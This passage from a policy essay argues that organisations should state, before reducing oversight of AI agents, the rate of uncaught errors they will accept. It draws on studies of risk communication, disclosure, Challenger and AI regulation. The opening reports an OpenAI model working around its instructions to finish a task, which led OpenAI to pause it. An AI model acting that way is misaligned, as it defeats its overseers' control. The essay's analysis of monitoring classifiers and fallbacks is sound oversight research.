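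OpenAI deserves credit for stopping and for explaining why. The blogger thezvi praises both decisions in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* but doubts that better monitoring fixes the underlying problem, that the model will work around its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI had not published a withdrawal condition beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether it should have paused earlier.

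### Why organisations seldom restore a check

OpenAI could pause this model fairly easily because only a limited group of its own staff used it. An organisation whose daily work depends on a reduced check stands to lose much more by restoring the full check.

Harding's withdrawal condition requires agents to stop acting without staff approval. Approving every action would take about 350 people working eight-hour days. Six months after the cut, most of those people will have left or moved to other jobs. If 20 remain, they can approve about 58,000 actions a day, so the agents would have to do 94% less work. Other teams may have promised customers delivery dates that depend on the agents' current speed. Restoring the check would cause an immediate and visible loss, while the errors it prevented would be hard to see.

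It may also be unclear whose job it is to respond. The manager who proposed the cut may have left, and the analyst who counts the planted misses may have no authority to stop the agents. Everyone can agree that the miss rate is too high while each waits for someone else to act.

An expiry date helps because the cut in oversight ends unless somebody renews it, even if no alarm has gone off. The date has to come soon enough to matter. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews its framework at least every 12 months, and has to update it sooner if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Because models change so often, the triggers for early updates matter more than the annual review, but somebody still has to decide whether a change is material.

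An automatic fallback takes effect without anyone having to make a decision at the worst moment. OpenAI partly moved towards one in August, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other workloads in which models used tools. Under the new procedure, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate, but people still have to order it, and doing so took hours in the September incident described earlier.

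OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models. The models' output stops automatically in one case, when that system itself fails. After a monitoring alert, someone still has to decide to intervene.

The hypothetical company could also have software change the agents' permissions as soon as the planted misses reach 31. The company should choose a fallback that it can staff. With 20 reviewers, it could have them check the riskiest 58,000 actions a day, leave harmless searches running, and suspend all other actions. If the fallback stopped all work, managers would be tempted to raise the threshold after the first false alarm.

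The company could also rehearse the fallback for a day every few months. This would show whether the reviewers still know the work, and planting test commands that day would provide a new baseline. After a real withdrawal, the agents should get their permissions back only when the repaired classifier has passed a test on fresh cases and a risk owner has signed a new acceptance.

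## Whether stating the number changes decisions

The hypothetical company had to plant 400 commands, sort a month of logs and write down an objection to fill in Harding's one-page record. That work is worthwhile only if it changes somebody's decision. The people who prepare the figures might become more careful about what they propose. Harding might reject a plan described as "11 uncaught dangerous actions a day" but approve the same plan described as "low risk". If the company publishes the figures, customers can react to them too. Researchers have studied all three effects, though mostly outside AI, and some of the results are discouraging.

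### Managers who read a number

National security officials often deliberately describe risks in words rather than numbers. Some worry that a percentage makes a guess look rigorous and that leaders will then act on weak evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with fictional plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Each reader saw either phrases such as "likely" or matching percentages such as 65%, chosen at random. Readers then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the plan and for waiting for more information.

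| Readers | Plans | Change in support when percentages replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the US National War College | All three | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials on a second military course | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three | −0.45 |

On average, none of these groups became bolder when given numbers. The second group of officials became clearly more cautious, by about half a standard deviation, and their support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The evidence from the War College is much weaker, because officials there reacted clearly to numbers in only one of the nine versions of the plans, a hostage rescue with middling odds, where support fell by 0.92. The second group read only that version, so the effect on officials may be specific to it.

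The number may have made people more cautious because the word understated the danger. Readers in the word group were told that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians. Friedman and colleagues had divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal bands and used the middle of each, which makes "unlikely" about 35%. But people usually take the word to mean about 16%, according to an earlier review that they cite. Although readers could see a diagram ranking the seven phrases, those who read "unlikely" may still have imagined about half the risk that the others saw in figures. A reader of Anthropic's undefined "very low" could underestimate the risk in the same way.

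More caution is not always better. Friedman and colleagues don't know whether their readers thought harder about the risks or just distrusted numbers. A manager who reads that a classifier will let through 11 dangerous actions a day might keep the existing reviewers, even if they let through 86 a day. Stating the classifier's number can improve the decision only if the manager also sees the number for the existing reviewers.

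### People who have to write one

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials, and another 1,561 people online, to estimate the chances that 35 statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who wrote percentages scored 14% worse for accuracy, mainly because they gave too many answers close to 0 or 100%. A phrase such as "almost certain" covers a range of probabilities, which may have kept the others from overstating their certainty. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the difference. Among the more accurate half, people who wrote numbers did about as well as those who chose phrases.

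A larger study casts doubt on whether numbers cause this problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries and found no meaningful difference between words and numbers. The officials were badly overconfident either way. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The second result is more worrying for risk acceptance, because events these officials considered a one-in-ten risk were closer to one in three.

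Some officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, which lowered their average error score from 0.291 to 0.274. The score is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250. The training closed about 40% of the gap to that score, but the average trained official still did worse than 0.250.

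These were quick surveys, and the officials had no data to consult. The miss rate on Harding's page comes from 400 test cases, so intuition can distort it less. Overconfidence could still affect the base rate, which is estimated from a single month of logs, and the assumption that the planted commands resemble real ones. Professional estimators may also be more careful at work than in a survey. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

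The company could copy the training with little effort by showing the writer of each new estimate how earlier estimates compared with later audits. Some people may resist this. According to Friedman, the US intelligence community has traditionally opposed systematic scoring of its judgements because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

### Having to justify the decision

Signing also makes Harding accountable, since Harding may later have to explain why 11 errors a day seemed acceptable. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews many psychology experiments on how expecting to explain oneself affects judgement. It finds that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

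Having to justify an opinion helps most when people learn about the requirement before they form the opinion, and when they don't know their audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it. People who have already made up their minds tend to spend their effort on defending themselves.

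Managers often know exactly what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led these managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Hall (2015), in a review of research on accountability in organisations, adds that other studies have linked accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

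If Harding answers to a chief executive who clearly wants faster agents, accountability could make the record worse, because Harding would have a reason to prefer the base rate that gives 11 errors a day over the one that gives 22. The Nimrod safety case had a different problem. It failed partly because the people who wrote it had already assumed that the aircraft was safe. The company could avoid both problems by naming the risk owner before anyone runs the tests and having an auditor with no stake in the result question that person about the method.

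### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

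Past experience supported the engineers' estimate over the managers'. A range safety officer had looked at almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle by then was about 22% on the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

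The Shuttle programme had estimates of the failure rate, including a fairly accurate one, and kept flying. Feynman describes how the reviews before each launch gradually became less strict. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable, before a failed seal destroyed *Challenger*. Nothing in Feynman's account suggests that an estimate of 1 in 100 would have stopped a launch, or that anyone had to explain to the engineers why their figure was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

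A nuclear operator's estimate has more influence because the NRC can refuse the operator's request. The hypothetical company could give its estimate similar influence by requiring the risk owner to settle any large disagreement before signing. Harding's record includes one such disagreement, Nowak's view that the base rate could be wrong, but Harding was free to go ahead anyway.

### Restaurant grades

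Publishing a number lets people outside the organisation act on it. For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was the letter grades for restaurant hygiene that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. The economists Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

The last of these findings has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California, and were already falling when grading began. The original method produced the same apparent benefit in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed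 their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles declined relative to the rest of California. The decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California alone, and they suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, the response to that reply, adds two earlier years of data to their analysis and finds no evidence of an effect. Whether restaurant grading reduces illness more generally is still an open question. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of the state and linked grading to fewer infections.

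Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have changed how restaurants behaved. The 20% figure itself also seems to have influenced officials for many years before anyone checked it against better data. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since 2003, and the drop in illness was cited in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

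### Surgeons' death rates

A published error rate can also change behaviour in a way that improves the number but harms people. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after heart bypass surgery. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that aren't in any database. A surgeon could therefore improve their published rate by turning away the patients most likely to die.

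Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the two states began publishing report cards, their bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients in the two states did not become healthier, so the change came from the choice of whom to operate on. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

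Sicker heart attack patients did worse as a result. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The effect on their death rate was less certain. The report cards had some benefits, since severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication left patients worse off and raised costs, at least in the short run.

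Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements, partly because they counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons refuse the riskiest patients, the death rate among those they accept falls even if more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone who went into hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

An AI company could improve its published miss rate in the same way. Suppose its agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a day. The classifier misses 8 of the 20 that are hard to judge and 3 of the other 80, so the overall miss rate is 11%. The company then exempts the category of hard actions from the classifier, perhaps because it also causes the most false alarms. The published miss rate falls to 3 in 80, or under 4%, while the number of uncaught dangerous actions rises from 11 to 23. To prevent this, the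 company has to report misses as a share of all dangerous actions its agents attempt.

### Whether a stated rate gives permission

An organisation might also treat its accepted error rate as an allowance. If the customer-service firm sets a limit of 50 bad replies a month and currently sends 20, its staff may see no reason to investigate until the count approaches 50. A developer that published a 17% miss rate may feel that customers harmed by a miss had fair warning.

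Experiments on conflicts of interest give some support to this worry. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers who disclose a conflict can give more biased advice than those who keep it secret. In the main experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some of these advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

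The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested $20.16, while those whose reports disclosed the conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated their own private estimates, from $3.32 to over $7. The guessers marked down the disclosed advice a little more, but not enough to make up for this. They earned less than they would have without the disclosure, and their advisers earned more.

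The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. Another possible explanation is "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to mislead someone they have already warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports stronger evidence for the second explanation. Participants in a follow-up study judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

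A miss rate is more useful than the disclosure in the coin experiment, which revealed the direction of the bias but not its size, so guessers could not know whether to subtract $2 or $7. A customer who knows that a classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, and has some idea of how often such actions occur, can estimate how many will be missed. This makes it easier for the customer to respond sensibly, but it does not stop the developer from feeling licensed by having disclosed it.

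The advisers also had no way to avoid their conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether disclosure works differently when advisers can avoid it. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, and their advisees could see only a small corner of it. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired again. The average advice overshot the true number by 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it. A second group could refuse the payment scheme that created the conflict. In that group, 63% accepted the scheme if nobody would know, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. The average overshoot was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it. Among advisers who chose the conflict, disclosure did not significantly increase the bias.

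An organisation should state the error rate it accepts before it reduces oversight, while it can still change its mind. If it has to publish that its reviewers catch 95% of dangerous actions and their replacement will catch 89%, it may decide to keep the reviewers, at least for the riskiest actions. Once the reviewers have left, the organisation cannot easily avoid the extra errors, and it is more likely to use disclosure as an excuse for them.

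Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose the worse draw, 52% did so when the adviser had not disclosed this interest, and 81% when the adviser had. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because refusing would suggest that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to give in if they could decide in private or had time to think. Harding should likewise read the record alone, some days before the meeting where the agent team hopes to get a signature.

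None of these experiments involved an error rate or an organisation, and students guessing the value of coins had no professional reputation to protect. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) reports mixed laboratory evidence on whether disclosure works. In some studies, feedback, sanctions and professional norms appeared to reduce the perverse effects. Cain and Banker are sceptical of the favourable results because those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people will treat a stated error rate as permission to make that many errors. A duty to keep reducing errors below the limit, as the ALARP principle requires, would guard against this.

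### Evidence from AI developers

The evidence for AI is only anecdotal. None of the cases described earlier shows that a stated miss rate or residual risk delayed, narrowed or reversed a cut in oversight. Anthropic made auto mode the default less than five months after publishing its 17% miss rate. METR's first review led Anthropic to revise its argument about automated research, but METR already agreed with the rating.

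xAI provides the closest parallel to the Shuttle, since it apparently released a model that failed one of its two numerical limits and later dropped them both. OpenAI, by contrast, did withdraw its staff's access to a long-running model, but it acted because the model had misbehaved, and it had not published a limit beforehand. The trial by Barrett and colleagues, in which writing down what people understood about a system changed its design, involved a fictional company and did not test the effect of a number.

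These cases probably understate how often a stated error rate changes a decision, because a decision to keep oversight in place may never become public. A manager who sees a 30% miss rate and keeps the reviewers has nothing to announce, while a company that launches a feature usually publishes a post about it. Developers could correct for this by publishing a list of the cuts to oversight they considered, with the error rate they measured for each and what they decided. If they went ahead with every cut, whatever the rate, the numbers probably had little influence.

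### An experiment that would help

The developer of a coding agent could test the effect of a stated number on its own business customers. When a customer's administrator tries to replace manual approval with a classifier, the developer could randomly show one of four screens:

| Group | What the administrator sees or does | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that the classifier may occasionally miss a dangerous action | None (comparison group) |
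| 2 | Reads the miss rates of the classifier and of human reviewers | Reading a number |
| 3 | Reads the same rates and enters the highest miss rate the company will accept | Writing a number |
| 4 | Does the same, knowing that everyone who uses the agent will see the limit | Publishing a number |

The developer would record how many administrators postpone the change, keep manual approval for the riskiest actions, or restore it later if the miss rate rises. It should also estimate how many dangerous actions get through in each group, including those that skip the classifier. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake of the early studies of surgeons.

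Suppose 10% of administrators in the comparison group keep some manual approval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the developer would need about 100 administrators in each group. To detect a rise to 12%, it would need about 3,800. A large developer could probably recruit either number within months.

That experiment would not show how senior people decide whether to release a frontier model, because such decisions are too rare to randomise. Researchers could instead give experienced risk owners realistic but invented proposals to reduce checking. Some reductions would be safe, and others would let through far too many errors. Each risk owner would see the risk described in words, as a number, or as a number next to a limit set beforehand.

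Friedman and colleagues could measure only whether numbers made people more cautious, because their fictional plans had no right answer. With these proposals, the researchers would know which cuts risk owners should reject. The numbers would have improved decisions if they led risk owners to reject more of the bad cuts and still approve as many of the good ones. If risk owners rejected more of both, the numbers might only have made them more cautious.

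## How organisations could be made to state the number

Organisations have reasons to keep an accepted error rate to themselves, so many will state one only if a law, a customer or an insurer requires it. Several laws already require organisations to report the errors of their AI systems, or to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But none of the rules in the table requires an organisation that plans to reduce a check to first publish the rate of uncaught errors it will accept afterwards.

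| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Number, judgement or process |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, starts December 2027 or August 2028 | A number for accuracy, and a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | A judgement against criteria the developer sets |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | A number for past errors, but no limit |
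| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published process |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | A published process |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, starts in January 2027 | A published process, with audits from 2028 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | A written judgement when an agency waives a safeguard |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce the risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. Article 15 requires it to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. These duties come close to requiring the provider to state an accepted error rate, but the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, and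 the provider need not publish its thresholds.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment extending the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and ComplexDiscovery gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act largely leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider, and a bad choice can make the number useless. Suppose the hypothetical company declared the share of all actions that its classifier classifies correctly. Out of a million actions a day, the classifier misses 11 dangerous ones and, at the March false-alarm rate, wrongly blocks about 4,000 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 99.6%. A classifier that never blocked anything would misclassify only the 100 dangerous actions and would score 99.99%.

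The declared accuracy also describes the AI system, not the people who check it. If an employer used to review every rejection by a hiring system and now reviews one in twenty, the declared accuracy stays the same, but more wrongly rejected applicants go unnoticed. The customer-service model and the coding agents in the earlier examples would probably not count as high-risk.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer sets criteria in advance for accepting each severe risk, usually in tiers of model capability, and allows a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. It can estimate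 the risk in numbers or words, so the code doesn't require it to state an accepted error rate. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how it follows this code, which probably explains why xAI's framework has such similar wording.

### State laws and federal waivers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

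SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the law does not require numbers, this ban may encourage developers to be vague. California could prove that a developer's miss rate was 17% rather than the 5% it claimed, but it would struggle to disprove a claim that a risk was "low".

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit would make a stated limit much more credible. But if a developer has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor can check little beyond whether the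 developer followed its procedure.

The US government also has a rule for waiving its own AI safeguards. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits. The practices include testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary with its reasons.

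A waiver therefore resembles Harding's record in that an official with authority accepts a risk in writing. But the officer does not have to estimate how many more errors will get through, or name a result that would end the waiver. The memorandum could reasonably require both. For example, an officer might waive human review of disability claims because it delays payments. The public could judge that decision far better if they could read in the summary that reviewers correct 40 wrong refusals a month and that 2,000 people are waiting.

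### The error rates that online platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest working example of a duty to publish error rates. Article 15 requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the software they use to find and remove posts that break the law or their own rules. Since July 2025, an official template has specified accuracy, recall (the share of rule-breaking posts the software catches) and precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules).

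*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the overall figures, with recall converted into a miss rate. The last column is calculated from the other three, on the assumption that each platform measured all three on the same set of items.

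| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 48% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 27% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 13% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 7% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 5% | no share fits |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 6.2% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | about 75% |
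| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 99.85% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 0.04% | about 59% |

TikTok's figures show how the calculation works. For every 1,000 items that break the rules, TikTok's software misses 62 and catches 938. At 97.6% precision, it also removes about 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 errors. An accuracy of 91.8% means 82 errors per 1,000 items of any kind. These figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items in the test broke the rules.

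TikTok probably tested its software on items that people or software had already flagged, since nobody thinks that 96% of its videos break its rules. Such a test leaves out most of the violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, where unnoticed violations would count as misses. Facebook's 48% and TikTok's 6.2% could therefore describe software of similar quality. Snapchat's accuracy is too low to fit its other two figures, so Snapchat must have calculated the three figures on different items or averaged them in different ways.

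YouTube's miss rate of 99.85% is hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If software took nearly all of those actions and caught only 0.15% of the items that broke the rules, users would have posted around 17 billion such items, or 36 for each of YouTube's monthly users in the EU. YouTube more likely used an unusual definition of recall, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

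The largest platforms must also break these figures down by language, because software that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

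The reports also conflict with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube's database entries show about 170,000 actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, compared with the 30 million in its report. Facebook reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is right, or whether the platforms made mistakes or interpreted the rules differently.

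The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says it is now easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But a platform that removes more posts may be catching more bad ones, wrongly removing more good ones, or hosting more bad ones. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, traces this reliance on counts to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies what they already published. The final list of required metrics was very similar to the questionnaire's. Companies calculated precision and recall for their own use but rarely published them. Davy calls the accuracy indicators that platforms had published by then "essentially meaningless". The harmonised reporting template improves on this by naming precision and recall, but it has not made platforms measure them in the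 same way.

### Testing a published target against complaints

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) identify a larger gap in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, which is that the Act requires a platform to report past errors but not to set a target beforehand. A platform can therefore publish a very high error rate without missing a target. The Act also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform could define it as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed, and could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

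Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, suggest that platforms declare an "error budget" in advance, which outsiders could test against the platform's own records. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and restores 47,000 of them on appeal. By its own standards, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so it missed its target. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the successful appeals should have been rejected. Removals that nobody appealed could only add to the number of wrong ones.

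The same method works for misses. If the platform correctly removes a million posts and later confirms from users' reports that it missed another 140,000, its catch rate was at most 88%. The hypothetical company could test its classifier in the same way. If the classifier blocked 89 dangerous actions a day, or about 2,670 a month, and staff and customers reported 600 confirmed misses in the same month, the catch rate would be below 82%, and the company could no longer claim 89%.

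The method can prove that an organisation missed its target but not that it met it, because a month with only ten reports might mean that there were few misses or that few people noticed them. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real data, but plenty of complaints are available. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe can also hear disputes. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre accepts cases about posts that a platform removed and about harmful posts that it left up, so it sees both kinds of error.

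### Why companies fear a written number

Harding's record could be very damaging in court. A lawyer for customers whose data leaked could use it to show that the company chose to let about 11 dangerous actions through rather than spend $111,000 a day on staff approval, and that a named engineer objected.

American companies learned this fear partly from the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car. In 1972 another car hit a Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring a 13-year-old passenger. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes an analysis in which Ford compared the cost of a safer fuel system, $137.5 million or about $11 a car, with benefits of $49.6 million, valuing each death at $200,000. Ford wrote the analysis in response to a proposed regulation, and it concerned fires after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, but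 according to Viscusi it was still used in court as evidence of Ford's callousness. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $3.5 million.

In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Viscusi reported a 2000 experiment testing whether jurors punish a company for having done a risk analysis. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that had decided not to spend $40 million on a change that would have prevented ten deaths. Different versions of the case described different analyses by the company. A later experiment with 206 people added two versions.

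| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | no lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by one engineer, which the company ignored (later experiment) | 89% | $3 million |
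| Analysis, plus an account of how similar ones had made other parts safer (later experiment) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method and put the highest value on life, $3 million, received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated that figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company safer. If so, a company that wrote down a realistic cost for a data leak might face a larger penalty than one that underestimated it.

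In the experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had analysed nothing, so the result does not show that keeping quiet is safe. The last row suggests that an AI company could defend itself better by showing several cases in which measuring had led it to keep a check. It might then face no larger award than a company that never measured.

The results may also apply poorly to real trials. The participants answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate, and a judge can reduce their award, as happened to Ford. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accuses the wider programme of mock-jury research on punitive damages of "avoidance, error and overreaching". MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied to Viscusi that the result should not surprise anyone after the Pinto controversy. Jurors might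 also mind an accepted error rate less than a price on human life, particularly if the rate was lower than the old check's, but nobody has tested this.

Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits has made cars less safe. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which it had by then linked to 13 deaths. A 315-page investigation that the company commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch, and GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". US transport regulators then valued preventing one death at $9.1 million, so preventing 13 was worth $118 million, more than the $100 million cost of a recall. GM might have acted sooner if someone had done this calculation. Viscusi infers that past lawsuits discouraged GM from doing it. That is plausible, but the lack of any mention of a study in the investigation does not prove it.

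### Protecting companies that measure

Viscusi proposes a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. A company that followed the federal government's method for analysing regulations, including the value it places on a life, could use its analysis in its defence if the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth. The injured person's lawyer could not introduce the analysis separately. A judge could instead tell jurors not to punish a company for measuring risk, but this might not work. Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions on punitive damages.

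One objection is that this would hide from victims what the company knew, which may be their best evidence. The company would also benefit from a favourable analysis even if it had rigged the inputs. Another problem is that no official method exists for measuring the miss rate of a check on AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI date from before frontier models. A legislature could limit the protection to records that a company signed before it cut the check and that were based on a test an outsider had repeated. It could also remove the protection if the company exceeded its own limit and carried on.

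Companies could instead file their error rates confidentially with a regulator. SB 53 already does something similar by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Confidential filing would keep useful information from attackers and let the regulator compare companies. But customers could not use the figures, and the public would have to trust that the regulator had enough skilled staff to question them. Companies would also still fear lawsuits unless the law kept their own copies out of court.

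Under a third approach, a court could treat it as evidence of negligence if an organisation reduced a check that protected other people and never measured the effect. This would help correct the present incentive, under which a company may be safer not knowing the effect. But in Viscusi's experiment, the company with the most careful analysis faced a median award $9 million higher than the company with none. An extra $2 million penalty for not measuring would still leave the careful company worse off, so this rule would probably also need a safe harbour.

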